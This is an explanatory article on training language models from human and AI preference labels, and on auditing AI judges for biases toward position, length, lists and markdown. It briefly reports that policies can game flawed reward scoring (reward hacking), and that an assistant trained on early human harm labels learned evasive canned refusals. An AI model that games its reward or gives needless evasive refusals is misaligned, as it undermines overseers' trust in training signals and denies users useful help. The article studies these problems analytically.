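# Human oversight of AI-generated preference labels: bias, errors and audits in automated feedback

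## How preference labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. A person reads a prompt and two responses, and picks one. The recorded choice is a preference label, and public datasets hold from ten thousand to a few hundred thousand of them. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of "post-training", the work that turns a model trained to continue text into a usable assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that RLHF often has to rely on noisier data than ordinary fine-tuning does, and on a stand-in for the real goal.

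Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now give much of the work to an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or score responses. When the labels come from an AI judge, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People still write the judge's instructions, label some of the same items to check its work (these are human reference labels), and investigate when the trained model behaves oddly. To do this well, they need to know how labels affect training, because some labelling errors cancel out and others grow.

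### One label, step by step

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was true at the model's last update and a suggestion to check a current source. The person chose the second response.

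Preference data can have problems before anyone labels it. The prompts may not resemble what users ask, and the two responses may be so alike that there is little reason to prefer either. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured the similarity of paired responses in public datasets and found many more pairs of similar responses in HH-RLHF, which comes from Anthropic, than in UltraFeedback, which has AI-made labels.

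The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual errors in judging responses: annotators see longer answers as more helpful, prefer fluent wrong answers to plain correct ones, and shift their standards over time. In the PRISM example, the chosen response is more accurate but also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

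The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, and usually little else. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that timestamps are often available, rater identities only sometimes, and workload or time on task hardly ever. Software can also store the two responses the wrong way round, and the people who made the choice may not notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare responses and then justify their choices. On some trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, presented as their choice. They raised no objection in 91% of 200 such swaps.

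Preference labels can train a model in two ways. The older method uses them to train a reward model, which can score any response. Reward models can pick up shortcuts from the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that a set of superficial features correlated with the models' preferences at +0.36 and with human preferences at −0.12. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. The policy may raise its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the stored pairs without a separate reward model.

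The updated policy writes new responses, which can become the next round's data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent human labelers summaries from the current policy alongside summaries from other sources, then retrained on all the comparisons collected so far. Fresh labels help when the policy has started to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. But if the first round favoured long responses, the second round's judge chooses among longer ones.

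### From choices to scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $r$ gives the score, or reward, of a response to that prompt, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

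Read backwards, the formula says that the score gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose a judge sees many pairs of equally good responses and picks the longer one 65% of the time. The fitted gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

in favour of length, where the right answer is zero. Now take a shorter response that is slightly better and that an unbiased judge would choose 60% of the time, a gap of about 0.41 in its favour. If the lean towards length simply adds to the judgement of quality, the net gap is about −0.21, and the better response now wins only 45% of the time. The label has changed sides.

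Optimisation can enlarge the gap a great deal. The usual objective rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over prompts and the policy's responses, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. If the two responses begin equally likely and the gap is 0.62, $\beta = 1$ gives odds of 65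 to 35 for the longer response, the same as the judge's ratio, while $\beta = 0.1$ gives odds of nearly 500 to 1. Real training runs don't reach the optimal policy, but they move towards it.

DPO uses the same solution in reverse. Since the best policy follows from the rewards, the rewards also follow from the policy, and one can write the Bradley–Terry probability in terms of the policy alone. The result is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

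$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $D$ for the dataset of stored pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over those pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one, so a reversed label trains the policy to favor the response that should have been rejected. Researchers have since derived a debiased version of the loss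 that uses a small sample of human labels to correct for errors in the AI-generated ones.

### Random error and systematic bias

Some label errors are random. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button is as likely to favor the longer response as the shorter one. These errors weaken the preference signal without reversing it. If a better response would win 80% of comparisons when every label is recorded correctly, it wins 74% when 10% of labels are flipped at random and 62% when 30% are. It still wins most comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, and two equally good responses each win half the time at any flip rate.

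Systematic bias shifts labels in one direction, as with the 65% judge, so collecting more labels does not cancel it. With 100 comparisons of equally good pairs, the measured rate will usually fall within about nine points of 65%; with 10,000, it will usually fall within about one. The extra data makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to the correct rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same distinction about people. They hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, and they point out that such a shift can remain after averaging even when each person works independently.

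Experiments on label noise have mostly used random flips. In 2024 Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in four preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on model and dataset. However, their predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. Accuracy barely reflects this drift because it depends only on which response has the higher score, not on the gap between the scores.

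Later work found that label errors can affect a reward model in ways that its accuracy barely reflects. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and flipped up to half the labels. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a change few audits would catch. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The correlation between response length and score in the smaller model also rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, so even random label errors can make a reward model more dependent on surface features. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a limit to how much label noise an 8-billion-parameter reward model could tolerate. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models,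 when a quarter of its labels were random, and 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu placed a 30% flip rate on the closest pairs, the smaller model disagreed with its clean-label counterpart on 40% of test pairs. Disagreement was 23% when the same number of flips fell on the clearest pairs, and 20% when they were spread at random. Real judges are least sure about close pairs, so random flips probably understate the harm of ordinary mistakes.

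In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label errors with systematic ones. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with labels flipped either at random or by length, to favour shorter responses. They also tested Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to tolerate unreliable labels. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

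| Method and type of flip | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point, while flipping 10% based on length lowered it by almost twelve, to barely above chance. DPO's scores do not fall steadily as length-based flips increase, which suggests a fair amount of variation between runs, but the difference between the two kinds of error is far larger than that. Dr. DPO performed well with random flips but did worse than guessing when 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length. Robust losses typically assume one noise rate for the whole dataset and correct every pair alike, as Cho,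 Ahn and Yun (2026) note in *PLC-DPO*, and a bias towards short responses breaks that assumption.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows a similar but weaker pattern. Its method's relative error in the fitted parameters was 0.25 lower than DPO's when labels were flipped at random, and 0.14 lower when the flips followed a feature unrelated to the true preference. All the methods compared had clean validation data for tuning, which a developer with a biased judge lacks.

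Even if training tolerates random label flips, it may not tolerate errors that consistently go in one direction. Random flips pull every win rate towards one half but keep the order of the responses, whereas a consistent bias can move a win rate past one half and reverse the order. Comparing the reward model's choices with test labels, the usual check, may not reveal this bias. If the same judge labels the training pairs and the test pairs, a reward model that has learned the judge's bias will match the test labels better as a result.

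### Measuring agreement

Developers therefore compare a judge's labels with someone else's. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same label. It can flatter them. If both approve nearly everything, they will agree nearly always, whether or not they share a standard. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate to expect by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse.

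*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, reports a case with high raw agreement but a kappa near zero. As one check on 400 test situations, two annotators judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they rejected none of the same items, so they agreed on 97.75% of them. Two people who accept that often would agree 97.77% of the time by chance, which makes kappa −0.010.

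Nine disputed items are too few to prove that the annotators were careless. But the 97.75% agreement is not evidence that they shared an idea of what makes a request bad, which is what a quality check needs to establish. In the same exercise, the annotators also judged whether each candidate reply was acceptable. They agreed less often on this question, at 87.72%, yet kappa was 0.728 because both annotators accepted many replies and rejected many.

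What counts as good agreement also depends on how often people agree with one another. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers matched researchers' choices 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers matched each other 73% of the time (±4 points). If each position on the screen wins about half the time, those rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.54 and 0.46. To reach them, the team gave labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. Agreement is lower on less controlled tasks. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, and the 50 people in the swap experiment matched that dataset's labels only 56% of the time. An AI judge that agrees with a single human label three times in four may therefore do about as well as another person would.

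Neither measure can detect a bias that both judges share. Two judges who always pick the longer response agree on every item and have a kappa of 1, provided the longer one is not always in the same position. Human reference labels reveal a bias only where people have less of it than the judge does, and length also influences people's choices. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, though it remained around 65% for the larger model.

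## Google's test of AI labels against human labels

An AI judge can agree with human labels as often as another person would and still train a worse model, because its mistakes may all be biased in the same direction. The direct test is to train two models on the same response pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and ask people which model they prefer. A team at Google ran this experiment in 2023, and its result is the strongest evidence that AI labels can replace human ones.

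### Constitutional AI, the forerunner

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful responses. They wrote two sets of 16 principles, together called a constitution. A model used the first set to criticise and rewrite its own responses to harmful prompts, and the team fine-tuned a new model on the rewrites. The new model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful content. A separate model chose the better response in each pair, in a multiple-choice format, according to a principle drawn at random from the second set. The team trained one reward model on these AI labels and 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the labels in the first RLAIF system.

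Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, but the test instructions put the second assistant at a disadvantage. Anthropic had collected its human harm labels earlier by asking annotators simply for the more harmless response, and those labels probably rewarded canned refusals. For the new test, it told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore marked down for evasiveness it had learned from those labels. Too much training on the AI labels also caused problems, as the assistant could add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to harmful prompts.

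### How Google's judge made a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the response pairs fixed and changing only the labels. It used three tasks that already had human labels. The summarisation task used Reddit posts and the 92,000 human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study. The helpful and harmless dialogue tasks each had more than 40,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, and the policy and reward models were PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest of three sizes in the study.

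The judge's prompt opened with either a "base" instruction, which was essentially to say which response was better, or a "detailed" one, which resembled the guidance given to human annotators and defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Some prompts then gave worked examples. The prompt ended with the two responses and an unfinished line, "Preferred Summary=", for the judge to complete. In some versions, the team first asked the judge to explain which response was better, then pasted its reasoning into the prompt before asking for the choice.

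Lee and colleagues did not simply record the judge's answer. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so they took the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1$$

If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens, the two are rescaled to a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4. This preserves the judge's uncertainty about close pairs. Training on the label moves the reward model's score gap for that pair towards ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A hard label records only that the first response was preferred, so training on it keeps widening the gap. Bai and colleagues had also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When their judge reasoned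 before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they got the best results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Position bias

AI judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by giving the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 Large did so for 18% of pairs, Small for 21% and Extra-Small for 56%. Choosing at random would give 50%. When Large chose the same position both times, it was the first position in 94% of cases, while for Small and Extra-Small it was the second in 91% and 99% of cases respectively.

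The team corrected for position bias by averaging the soft labels from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for A. If the judge responds only to position, A gets nearly 1 in one order and nearly 0 in the other, so the average favours neither response. Averaging therefore turns position bias into a weaker label, but it requires a second call to the judge. It doesn't correct a preference for length or formatting, because these are the same in both orders.

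### Agreement with human labels

With its best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Changing the prompt made only a modest difference. Asking the model for its reasoning helped with summaries. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and including eight examples cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Model size mattered more: agreement on summaries fell to 73.8% with PaLM 2 Small and 62.7% with PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

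Lee and colleagues compared the judge's 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in OpenAI's study. The comparison probably favors the judge, because they scored it only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, and people would probably agree more on those pairs too.

Agreement with human labels also did not reliably predict how training would turn out. The team trained two summarisation policies on AI labels from different prompts. The labels agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time for the first policy and 78.0% for the second, and people preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. Yet the second policy's reward model matched held-out human labels less often than the first's, 74.2% against 77.9%.

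Going by the same measure, one would have expected human labels to win on all three tasks. Reward models trained on human labels matched held-out human choices more often than those trained on AI labels on summaries (79.3% vs. 74.2%), helpfulness (76.0% vs. 67.8%) and harmlessness (72.1% vs. 69.7%).

### What the human raters did

The claim of parity is based on human ratings of the finished models' responses. For summaries and helpful dialogue, raters read a post or conversation and ranked several models' responses by quality, without ties. The researchers then calculated how often each model ranked above each of the others. For harmless dialogue, many responses were equally safe, so raters marked each one separately as harmless or harmful. The study used about 2,000 sets of responses, with three raters for each, for a total of about 18,000 ratings. Agreement among the raters was between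 0.6 and 0.7 on Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1.

In the table, the baseline is the policy before reinforcement learning. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of what each result would have been if the responses had been equally long.

| Task and measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
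| Summaries: RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF beats RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: baseline rated harmless | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLHF rated harmless | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLAIF rated harmless | 88% | 91% |

On the first two tasks, the raters had no significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF. On summaries, length accounts for about half of both methods' advantage over the baseline. RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. Because their lengths were so similar, the two methods remain about equal after adjusting for length.

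RLAIF's twelve-point lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret because the human labels for that task came from Anthropic's early collection, and Google's raters were different people following different instructions. The result shows that PaLM 2's labels suited Google's raters better than those particular human labels did, but not that AI labels are better for harmlessness in general.

An overall ranking can also hide differences in how two models fail. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Annotators who didn't know which model wrote which summary then ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The researchers found no significant difference, though a sample that small could reveal only a large one. An AI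 judge also had some influence on the RLHF side, because the researchers picked the final version of each policy using a language model's verdicts on several candidates, along with their own reading of about a dozen examples.

### A smaller judge, and no reward model

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy it trained, so the gains might have depended on a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The smaller judge had agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs and had chosen the same position in both orders on more than half of them, but averaging over both orders evidently left enough signal to train on.

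They also tried removing the reward model, which goes out of date as the policy's responses move away from its training data. In "direct RLAIF", the judge scores each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities for the ten numbers,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

which the researchers then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. With Extra-Small as the judge, raters preferred this policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those of the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length). On helpful dialogue it beat the baseline 66% of the time. There the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, meaning an identical saved copy of the model, so the policy improved without help from a stronger one.

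### The objection from weak demonstrations

Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, that AI feedback was getting credit for correcting the effects of poor training examples. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which are example responses for it to imitate. Many open models at the time learned from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations instead.

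The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several open models in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts and used no preference labels. They then had GPT-4 compare each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

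AI feedback raised most models' win rates by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses did as well or better for every model, and when GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations as well as the labels, the labels added little. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. In one set of runs with a Mistral model, DPO with AI labels gained 14.4 points, and the best of five runs with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO gained 3.4. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses beat PPO by about 20 points, although the researchers suspected that their limited computing budget had hurt PPO's results.

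Their explanation is that preference training can only reinforce responses the model already produces. They illustrated this with a toy problem of 100 possible responses, in which the teacher's typical response ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on labels of the student's own responses improved it, but imitating the teacher led to a higher average reward because the student produced hardly any excellent responses to reinforce.

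Part of this objection applies to Google's summarisation result. The baseline was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to these 79% of the time. Fine-tuning on summaries by PaLM 2 Large might have worked just as well, but Lee and colleagues did not report trying it. However, weak demonstrations cannot explain the parity between RLAIF and RLHF, since both started from the same kind of baseline. A stronger judge also cannot explain the gain on helpful dialogue, because the starting policy itself was the judge.

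The scoring also leaves some doubt because no people rated the models. Sharma and colleagues used the same model to label and to evaluate, which they expected to favour AI feedback. But if GPT-4 prefers text like its own, the models that imitated GPT-4 benefited too. Imitation also needs a better model to copy, which a laboratory training its strongest model may not have. Sharma and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback, and they expected AI feedback to work well where the sampled responses include good ones and the labels are accurate.

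### What laboratories do now

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the price gap between AI and human labels has widened. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. In his 2026 textbook, Lambert puts an AI label at less than a cent and a human one at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. In the technical reports of 2025 and 2026, AI judges supply the reward signal directly, as in Google's last experiment, and human data is used mainly to train or anchor the judges.

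NVIDIA follows this pattern. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model, an AI judge that writes out its reasoning before it scores. The training data combined NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference dataset with human votes from the public comparison site LMArena and synthetic safety examples. Lambert notes that NVIDIA gets human preferences from the data company Scale AI. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this mix, with a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so 16 responses would take 120 comparisons. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards to favour shorter responses when quality is equal.

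DeepSeek has moved further from human labels. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the conventional reward model, and the policy scores responses against rubrics, or written lists of criteria. DeepSeek trains the model to judge and answer together and reports good results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This makes labels cheap, but the judge is then likely to share the policy's blind spots.

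Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combines rewards from fixed rules, trained reward models and AI judges. Its report *GLM-5* (2026) describes the rules as precise but narrow. Reward models give steady scores that a policy can learn to exploit, while AI judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. Zhipu also gives the policy responses written by human experts as examples of style, because training on AI-written text alone tends to make responses verbose and formulaic.

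The large closed laboratories disclose less. Lambert writes that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, and that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He finds that AI demonstrations have largely replaced human ones, but that companies keep buying human preference labels even though academic studies report similar results from AI labels. Human labels may give companies finer control over how a product behaves, but Lambert knows of no study that has tested this.

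His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Human labels may be more biased than this suggests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two human-feedback datasets and found that annotators' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

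## Judges that prefer lists, length and formal tone

Averaging over both orders, as Google did, corrects position bias but not presentation bias, a preference for length, format or tone regardless of the quality of the content. Presentation bias is hard to measure because every response has a length and a format, and people care about both. An auditor has to find out how much weight people give to presentation before concluding that the judge gives it too much.

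### The Microsoft–Yonsei audit

Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University in Seoul released a new version of *Auditing the Judge* in November 2026. The team began with disagreements between people and models and looked for features that might explain the models' choices, whereas earlier audits mostly tested judges for biases suspected in advance. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the team used five public preference datasets to collect 1,830 cases in which unanimous human judgements contradicted the models.

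Unanimity matters because a single disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Suppose a person and a judge each pick the better response 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong. If three such people all disagree with the judge, the judge is wrong about 90% of the time. The calculation fails if the people share a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, because their errors are then not independent.

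The team's framework, HUB-J, automatically derived human-readable candidate features from the disagreements. EconoTimes lists five: comprehensive-list formatting, a focus on implementation, professional tone, technical jargon and narrative structure.

A feature may be common in the disputed responses by coincidence, so the team tested the candidate features on other cases, where the judge and people had agreed. They changed one feature of the input, gave the pair to the judge again, and counted how often its choice reversed. Reversals are easier to interpret in these cases because, if the change doesn't affect quality, each one moves the judge away from the human choice.

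Lists had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of choices on average. The rates were 19.6% for implementation focus, 15.4% for professional tone, 8.3% for jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reversed its choice in 39.4% of the list rewrites. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's choice 36.6% of the time.

Almost any rewrite would reverse some choices, because judges are inconsistent on close pairs. The 7.9% rate for narrative structure is a rough estimate of how many, provided the rewrites were equally extensive. The rate for lists is more than three times as high. Both rates might be higher on an ordinary dataset, because cases in which people and the judge agree probably include more clear-cut pairs than usual, and a change of format is less likely to reverse those choices.

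An audit can also search for unknown biases without human labels. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a "teacher" model to insert basic biases into a dataset and tests how the judge responds. This is easier to scale than collecting disagreements between people and models, but it can't show whether people share the preferences it finds. HUB-J starts from those disagreements, so it can't detect a bias that people and models share.

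### Whether a rewrite can leave quality unchanged

All these tests assume that one can change the presentation of an answer and leave its quality alone. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state the assumption formally for a judge that scores one answer at a time. Let $s(x)$ be the judge's score for an input $x$, and let $T$ be a transformation that preserves the answer's facts and logical structure. An unbiased judge satisfies

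$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Any significant difference between the two sides counts as bias.

The assumption that quality stays the same is safe when a transformation leaves the answer's wording alone. Xu and colleagues put "GPT-4:" in front of an answer, or added a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. If the score changes, the quality of the answer cannot be the reason. Other transformations edit the text itself. To test length, a language model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases, and to test tone, it added some neutral, scholarly terms. The researchers had people rate both kinds of rewrite and found that rated quality held steady.

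Turning an answer into a comprehensive list changes it more than adding a few phrases does. The rewriter may add points that the original lacked, and breaking an argument into bullets can remove the words that connected its steps. Halving an answer usually removes content, so a judge that then changes its choice may be right. Some of the reversals in the audit may therefore be justified, and the effect of presentation alone is probably smaller than the raw reversal rates.

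*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) suggests a more practical standard: if the goal is to match people, AI verdicts should be corrected relative to human preferences. A gap between the two may come from a flaw in the model, a harmless difference or a bias in people. A list can change the quality of an answer, so by this standard it may affect the judge's verdict, as long as it has no more effect than it has on human readers. Testing this requires people to compare the answer with and without the list.

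### Markdown, length and position in five judges

Soumik (2026) ran a small test of this kind as part of a larger comparison in *Judging the Judges*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Soumik tested five models between April and June 2025, comparing nine ways of prompting and combining judges, including a bare prompt.

To measure format bias, Soumik had a model write the same answer to each of 50 questions in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the prose version. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and +1 means the judge always chose markdown. To measure length bias, each of the 50 pairs had a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer version, averaging 178 words, that added no new facts.

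The table also shows a "combined" method, in which the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step. It does this once with the responses in each order, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The last two columns give agreement with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of questions and model responses.

| Judge | Markdown bias, bare prompt | Length bias, bare prompt | Length bias, combined | Human agreement, bare prompt | Human agreement, combined |
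|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, far below the markdown bias of four of them. But Soumik measured position bias on pairs of identical responses, where a tie is easy to spot. On real pairs, response order still changed a fair number of verdicts.

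If a judge never declares a tie, a score of +0.76 means it picks markdown 88% of the time. A reward model trained on its labels would learn a gap of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, in favour of markdown. The judge in the earlier example, which picked the longer response 65% of the time, produced a gap of only 0.62.

People had a much weaker preference for markdown. Two annotators looked at 30 of the format pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 18 points, so the difference is convincing for a judge at 97% but much less so for one at 73%.

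Judges may also be partly right to favour markdown. Claude and Gemini Pro chose it for every maths question. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference, Gemini Pro's score fell to +0.25, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. If so, a judge that favours them in those answers is partly responding to quality. The human check was too small to settle this for individual topics.

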